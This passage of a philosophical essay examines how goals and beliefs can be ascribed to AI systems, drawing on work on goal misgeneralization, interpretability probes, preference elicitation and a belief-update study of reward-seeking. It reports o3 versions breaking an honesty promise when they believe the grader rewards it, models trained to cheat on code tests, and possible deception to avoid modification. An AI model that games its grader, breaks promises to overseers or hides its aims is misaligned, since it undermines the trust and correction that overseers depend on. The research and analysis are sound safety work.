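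*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for reward functions written as code, which people can read and check. The programming language and the kind of code the model tends to write limit which reward functions the search considers. The model would probably never propose a reward for stowed parcels, but this is because it learned from human code, and Stan's community would have trained a different model.

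### Measures of agency and goal-directedness

Some researchers ask whether a system pursues any goal at all. In *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg 2018), an object moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If it is a device, each movement depends only on its last movement and what is in front of it. If it is an agent, it heads for a goal, with occasional mistakes. Orseau and colleagues give the two hypotheses equal prior probabilities, then use Bayes' rule to update them on the object's path. An object that went straight to the magenta balloon was about 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device, while one that followed the walls was almost certainly a device.

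The verdict on the second object depends partly on which goals the researchers considered, and they considered only four, one for each balloon. If staying close to a wall had been on the list, an object that followed walls would have looked much more like an agent. In theory, one could include every computable reward function and halve its prior probability for each extra bit in its shortest program, but the probabilities would then depend, again, on the choice of programming language. Orseau and colleagues accept that their answer is a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's background knowledge.

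MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function with some degree of competence. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. One that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69 (ln 2), the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese, which is another case of the anti-greedy planner, also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for mice that do worse than chance, which would amount to assuming that agents aren't anti-rational.

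They also need to exclude the trivial utility function, on which a system wants to do whatever it does. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest score. They therefore let researchers choose which variables the utility function may depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* usually allows utility to depend on just one variable. Like the requirement that utilities attach to outcomes, these restrictions exclude (c) by assumption but don't exclude (b). Before 2030, the robot gets the same score for (a) and (b).

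The measure can also favour a narrower goal than the one a system was built for. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent in a grid reach any square in a region, and varied the region's size from one square to four. As the region grew, the agent's score for the actual reward fell, because an easier task provides less evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted its behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares, as if only those were its goal.

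### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, try to show that some concepts carry over between any two good predictors, whatever vocabularies they start with. If they are right, we might be able to say which concepts are privileged without appealing to our interests or to metaphysics.

Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, which is something in their model that they don't observe directly. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

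- *Mediation*: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is roughly such a variable for a gas in equilibrium. We can measure it in any sizeable region of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of a distant one.

Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation but can otherwise be anything. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of his if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, X₁ and X₂ both contain the information in it. Because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, any information they share must be in his variable, so his determines hers. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his variable. Alice's variable can be a function of his in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each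 determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches, and the theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that is.

Suppose that two cameras watch the short corridor from opposite ends, and that random specks appear in each image. We can see from either image whether the corridor is blocked, and once we know that, we can't learn anything about one image from the specks in the other. So whether the corridor is blocked is a natural latent variable. Let a corridor be "brocked" if it is blocked before 2030 or clear afterwards. If the images don't show the date, knowing that the corridor is brocked doesn't fully explain why they agree. Stan also has to keep track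 of the date, and he can then work out whether the corridor is blocked. So he can't explain the images without information that determines our concept. This improves on comparing the lengths of definitions in a language that someone has chosen.

But suppose that each image carries a date stamp. The combination of "blocked or clear" with the date is then natural, and so is the combination of "brocked or not" with the date, because each combination determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that natural latent variables for the same observables always correspond one to one. Their conditions therefore identify a body of information but give no reason to prefer our way of dividing it up to Stan's.

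This is a serious limitation for ascribing goals, because a utility function can assign any values to the states of a natural latent variable. Interpretation (b) depends on a parcel's location and the date, and both may be natural in this sense. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Natural latent variables often don't exist, even approximately. Where the trucks go after leaving the bay can't be a natural latent variable for the robot's observations if none of them depend on it. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of minds to converge on these variables, but offer that as a plausible consequence rather than a theorem.

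### Going right or getting the coin

A preference for natural contents doesn't help choose between two goals when both are natural. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left and has to collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the end of the level required the same behaviour. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

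Neither goal is gerrymandered. A place on the right is perhaps easier to define in physical terms than a coin, but that would be a poor reason for deciding what the agent wanted. Its behaviour in the new levels was much better evidence. The coin had always been next to a tall wall, so the agent might have been heading for walls instead, but further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured going right.

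When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to go for the coin after more experience in the new levels, although it received no rewards there. The original rewards fitted both goals, so something in its learning algorithm must have made it favour the coin.

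Simplicity can still be evidence about which goal a machine has acquired. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up goals that are easier to learn than the intended one. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This suggests that colour was simpler than shape for that network to learn, but it isn't evidence about which properties are fundamental.

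We need new tests even if we know a system's goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has exact information on how well two treatments work for its usual patients and always aims for the best average result. It then has to treat people whose blood pressure another drug has altered. One model of the disease gives the treatments average scores of 0.2 and 0.8 for these patients, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.4. Both models fit all the AI's data, so its past behaviour doesn't show which treatment it will choose.

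Tests also depend on an assumption about how a system plans. The CoinRun agent's behaviour is consistent with its having wanted the coin all along, but having a planner that failed whenever the coin wasn't at the end of a level. To tell a wrong goal from a lack of competence, Langosco and colleagues use a definition based on Orseau's comparison of agents and devices, which requires a prior probability for each reward function. If the agent dodges every obstacle and then runs past a coin in plain view, it is more reasonable to conclude that it didn't want the coin than that it was skilful in every other way but couldn't notice coins.

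## Ascribing beliefs and goals to language models

We can ask a language model what it wants, whereas the CoinRun agent could only run and jump. But the model's answers are more behaviour to interpret, so they don't establish what it wants. Taking them at face value means assuming that the model is sincere and means what we would mean by the same words. Researchers do have a great advantage over anyone who interprets people, because they can read every number inside the model, change some of them and run it again.

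A language model is a neural network that takes text, divided into words or parts of words called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next token. A chatbot writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text.

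### Solving for a network's attitudes

Lewis asked how Karl's beliefs and desires follow from the physical facts about him. Chalmers proposes a similar task for AI, called computational interpretation, in which the interpreter works out a system's attitudes from the computational facts about it. For a neural network, these facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. The interpreter may also need facts about the network's surroundings. Engineers have nearly all the computational facts about a network, whereas nobody could collect all the physical facts about Karl.

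Chalmers's long-term aim is a running log of a system's attitudes. A log for a chess program might record that it has the goal of winning, has a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and now has the goal of making that move. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he lets the log include attitudes in a broader sense, such as a thermostat's goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. More systems have goals in this broader sense, but it is still just as hard to determine which goals they have.

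Interpreters usually work out what an internal state represents by looking at what it carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, they could then tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the activations associated with a black piece to those associated with a white one, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

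This kind of inspection can rule out interpretations that behaviour leaves open, such as that a system looks up every move in an enormous table. But the researchers had to label the squares before training the probes. Call a square "blite" if it is black before 2030 or white afterwards. Every square that had been black so far had also been blite, so a probe for blite squares would have been the same, with the same error rate, and changing the activations would have had the same effects.

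Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. To train a probe, researchers need examples where they already know the right answer. In a board game, they can look at the board to see whether a square is black, but they have no comparable way to check whether a system has a certain goal.

Another method, the sparse autoencoder, needs no labelled examples. It redescribes a network's activations in terms of millions of units, only a few of which are active at a time. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, one unit responded to texts and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Another unit, which researchers labelled "sycophancy", was active when the model flattered people. As Chalmers points out, someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so the unit may correspond to a habit of flattery rather than a goal.

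### Watching what a model does elsewhere

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that we can't identify a model's attitudes from its internals without studying how it behaves in many different circumstances. For example, they distinguish believing something from accepting it, where accepting it means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide what she says and fit with her other attitudes, so a probe that seemed to find one might have found the other. But acceptance changes with what is at stake, whereas belief should respond only to evidence. To find out which one a model has, we need to change the stakes and see what it does.

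A probe that seems to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true may instead be detecting whether experts widely believe it. We could test this with truths that experts reject. Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompt, the earlier conversation, the tools a model can use, and its weights and standing instructions. They borrow an analogy from neuroscience, in which someone who studies an ostrich feather by itself would not learn that feathers help birds fly.

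This is good advice about underdetermination by evidence, but it doesn't help with indeterminacy, because absurd interpretations can fit everything a model would do in any circumstances.

Friedman and Duede add that researchers can make progress while leaving open whether models have attitudes at all. That seems right if we only want to know how a model will behave in circumstances like those we have tested. But worries about hidden goals mostly concern circumstances that nobody has tested, and we need some view of the model's goals to say anything about those.

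### Marion Starlight

Some people think that language models don't believe or want anything. On one such view, they are like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald defend this view up to a point in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They argue that even a sentence nobody has written before can get its meaning from human text, if the model reliably preserves what makes such text intelligible.

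New names are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited its reference from the training data.

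Perhaps the name gets its reference from someone's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. But they expect that models without this training could do the task too.
- The model's makers. But they might have built the same model for some other purpose, such as measuring how probable sentences are.
- The user. But a random process might have produced the same prompt.
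- The reader. But if a frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain, we could learn about the weather from it, and the croak still wouldn't be an English word.

The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationists can accept this if ascribing attitudes to the model explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald count an explanation as good if its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to derive. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will probably say that Lu teaches students and reads French. We can easily predict this by supposing that the model believes what we told it, but we could hardly predict it by doing the calculations with the model's weights.

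These criteria give us a reason to ascribe some beliefs to the model, but they don't rule out perverse ones. An interpretation that swaps worlds the model can't tell apart makes the same predictions in the same circumstances. We find that interpretation harder to use, but Stan, who grew up with "stowed", might find ours harder.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations according to most leading theories, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Models that write software provide some evidence of such dispositions, since they divide a task into parts, test their code and change their plans when something fails. But their goals come from the user's instructions, many remember nothing between sessions, and slightly rewording a question can change their answers.

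### Bats, aardvarks and intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models have the intentions needed for meaning. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. What she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. Generalising from cases like this, they argue that without a speaker's intentions there is no fact about what a string of words means, because it could belong to infinitely many possible languages. On their view, when we find a chatbot's answer meaningful, we are pretending that a competent speaker produced it.

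They deny that models have such intentions partly because a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the network then repeatedly updates its encoding of each token based on the tokens before it. By the later layers, "bat" in a text about caves can have quite different activations from "bat" in a text about cricket, and the two sets of activations could play the role of Sita's two concepts.

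Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any beliefs a model has are about which tokens go together. But representing the world may be a good way to predict text. The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, but it developed states that track the board. Chalmers leaves open whether the attitudes of language models are mainly about words or about the world.

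They have a stronger argument, which resembles Putnam's about cats and cherries. Imagine a community whose language has the syntax of English but very different meanings. If its members happened to produce the same text as we do, a network trained on their text would have the same weights as one trained on ours. So the weights alone can't determine what the network's words mean.

This seems correct, but we can't conclude that the words mean nothing. The proof about swapping worlds shows that behaviour and evidence don't determine what people think either, yet few of us conclude that people have no thoughts. Lewis would add a preference for natural contents. Mandelkern and Linzen would appeal to history, since a model trained on our text can borrow the meanings our words already have. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a meaning requires an intention to borrow it. In Kripke's example,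 someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. But a model that answers questions about Napoleon's battles uses the name much more like a historian than like the aardvark's owner.

### Contents that we may not share

Even if models have attitudes, we may have no words for the contents of those attitudes. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that chatbots understand our questions and have beliefs and desires much like ours, but they also explore the possibility of alien contents. In one of their examples, an AI system searches medical records, weather reports and traffic data to find out why people in one area are dying younger. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. These may have something important in common that no human concept captures.

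Davidson held that we could have no reason to attribute thoughts to a creature we could not interpret at all. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories matched its own. Lewis's theory can allow for this better than Davidson's. If a system groups certain patients, birds and weather conditions together, and they share a natural property, that property is eligible to be thought about whether or not anyone has a word for it. An interpreter who considered only contents with short English descriptions would miss it.

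It is hard to tell a natural property that we don't recognise from a gerrymandered one. Cappelen and Dever describe a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, that another model tentatively associated with truth, skin or sun. Perhaps the neuron responds to a single property that we don't recognise, or perhaps it responds to several unrelated ones. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate unrelated properties, so that each unit represents only one. Researchers who prefer to describe a model in terms of these units are in effect preferring natural contents. According to Chalmers, though, just under half of the 34 million units in the study of Claude seemed interpretable. Claude itself did the interpreting, and because it learned from human text, it presumably recognises human concepts most easily.

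Cappelen and Dever suggest that we could deal with alien contents by looking for a content of ours that plays a similar role, or by learning to use the system's own concept. Either would matter for safety, because we can't simply instruct a system not to harm people if it has no concept of harm.

### Weights, conversations and characters

Charity requires an agent's attitudes to be largely coherent, so the interpreter has to know which behavior belongs to the same agent. Suppose a chatbot writes poetry with someone on Monday and plays chess with someone else on Tuesday. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two interpretations. Each conversation may have its own agent, so that Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. Or both conversations may involve one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

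In terms of Lewis's functions C and V, if there is one agent, its values V are the same in every conversation, and the prompt is evidence about what would please the user. If there are many agents, the prompt helps determine what each of them values. Both interpretations can fit everything the chatbot writes. The first needs only one set of values, but it implies that the chatbot is insincere whenever it contradicts itself to please different people.

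Suppose a chatbot tells a cheerful user that a drug is safe and an anxious one that it is dangerous. If these are two sincere agents, they have drawn opposite conclusions from almost the same evidence, since both have access to everything the chatbot learned in training. Charity counts against this interpretation. If it is one agent, it believes one of the claims and told the other user what they seemed to expect. We could test this by asking it, in both conversations, to choose a treatment for a patient. If it avoids the drug both times, it probably believes the drug is dangerous. If its choices vary as much as its statements do, it may have no stable belief about the drug.

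We could also interpret the character a model is playing. Suppose a user asks for a story about a smuggler. The smuggler wants to get past customs, while the agent in the conversation wants to write a good story. If the user says the story is over and the model offers to write a sequel, the smuggler's desires don't explain the offer. But if the model had access to real shipping records and started to change them, we would have good reason to ascribe the smuggler's desire to the agent using the tools. A report that a model is honest, or that it wants to escape, is therefore incomplete until it specifies the circumstances in which this is true.

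### The kind a model belongs to

For Lewis, the content of Karl's inner states depends on what those states typically do in members of his kind. A model's kind might consist of all the conversations that run on the same weights. This gives a sensible result for the Golden Gate unit. When researchers amplify it in a conversation where nobody has mentioned the bridge, it still represents the bridge because of what it does in ordinary conversations. Lewis's defective calculator has a number in its register for the same reason. But since all these conversations share their weights, nothing that went wrong in training could count as a fault. If training gave the model a strange desire, that desire would be typical of its kind.

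A broader kind might include every version of the model that its developer saved during training. These versions can behave very differently, so an average over them may describe none of them. If the kind included all language models, a pattern of activations in one network might also have no counterpart in a network with a different structure.

We could instead interpret a model as human unless proved otherwise, since people wrote most of the text that models learn from. But Chalmers finds it too chauvinistic to suggest that belief and desire depend on details of human psychology. It would also be risky to presume that a model has basic human desires. Friedman and Duede quote a list of typical features of desire, including that systems tend to desire what they need to survive. If we interpreted a chatbot as human by default, we would presume that it wanted to avoid being switched off, but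 whether it does is one of the things that safety researchers are trying to find out.

### Choices between sentences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model pairs of these descriptions and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also asked each question with the options in the opposite order, so that a tendency to answer "A" wouldn't be mistaken for a preference between the outcomes.

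Since a model's answers to the same question can vary, Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). On their model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0 and both have variance 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. They looked for the means and variances that best matched the answers.

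More capable models gave more coherent answers. One measure of incoherence was how often a model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models did this for fewer than 1% of triples, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce such a cycle 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

The coherence is striking, but it doesn't show what the values are about. The experiment assigns numbers to sentences, and we read the numbers as utilities of outcomes because we know what the sentences mean in English. Reinterpreting all 500 sentences would not change the numbers or the proportion of cycles. The eligible contents therefore come from the wording of the questions. That is reasonable if the models understand English as we do, but an interpreter who starts from the computational facts would have to establish that they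 do. A model might also have a goal that none of the 500 sentences describes.

The choices don't separate values from beliefs either. A model might prefer "AIs gain the legal right to own property" because it values such rights for their own sake, or because it expects them to make people richer. It might also be choosing what it thinks a helpful assistant would choose. Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability also applies, because giving the model a real task is a much bigger change than reversing the order of the options. A model that ranks one outcome above another in a questionnaire may do nothing to bring it about.

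### Changing a model's beliefs to find its aims

We could learn more about a model's aims if we could control its beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried this to find out whether models aim to do what their graders reward, where graders are the automated processes that score models' answers in training. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what the grader rewards behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models the belief that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

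They did this by training models further on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, that described what different parties preferred. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's preferences, and the results were misleading. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required a certain style of code. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. An observer who didn't know about this inference would have concluded that the model cared about European law.

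To prevent this, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each model and gave each copy documents about two parties with opposite preferences. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model favors the grader's preferences. A general tendency to imitate whatever the documents praise would not produce this difference, because both sets of documents praise both styles equally. The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party each time.

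They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
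| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns the documents say that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The change of belief multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. Højmark and colleagues also compared an open model with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests of its code. The average shift in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

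This is much better evidence about goals than a record of behaviour, because it shows how a model's actions change when one of its beliefs changes. It still assumes that the further training changes what the model believes without changing what it wants, and that the model has a concept matching the word "grader" in the documents. Højmark and colleagues defend the second assumption by calling graders, users and developers "natural abstractions" that any capable model has reason to represent. This amounts to preferring interpretations with natural contents, on the grounds that such concepts are useful to a model in training.

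The method also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it only to avoid modification. The second model might stop trying to please graders once they could no longer affect it, much as a robot might take parcels to the bay before 2030 and to the canal afterwards. But an ordinary desire to avoid modification, combined with a belief about when graders can affect the model, would explain this switch without a gerrymandered desire. A preference for natural contents therefore gives us no reason to rule out this kind of deception.

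The same approach could help when either a mistaken belief or a bad desire might explain what a model did. Suppose engineers ask a model to break into a network and tell it that the network is simulated, but they have accidentally connected the network to real companies. The model sees several signs that the companies are real and breaks in anyway. It may still have believed they were simulated, or it may not have cared whether they were real. Charity doesn't clearly favour either explanation, since the first makes the model's beliefs less reasonable and the second makes its desires worse.

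Engineers could train one copy of the model on documents that say such networks are always simulated, and another on documents that say they are often real. If both copies broke in, the better explanation would be that the model was indifferent to whether the companies were real. If only the first did, the original model had probably mistaken the network for a simulation. But the second copy might also have held back because it inferred that graders punish attacks on real companies. To rule that out, both sets of documents would have to say that the grader rewards a successful break-in whether or not the companies are real.
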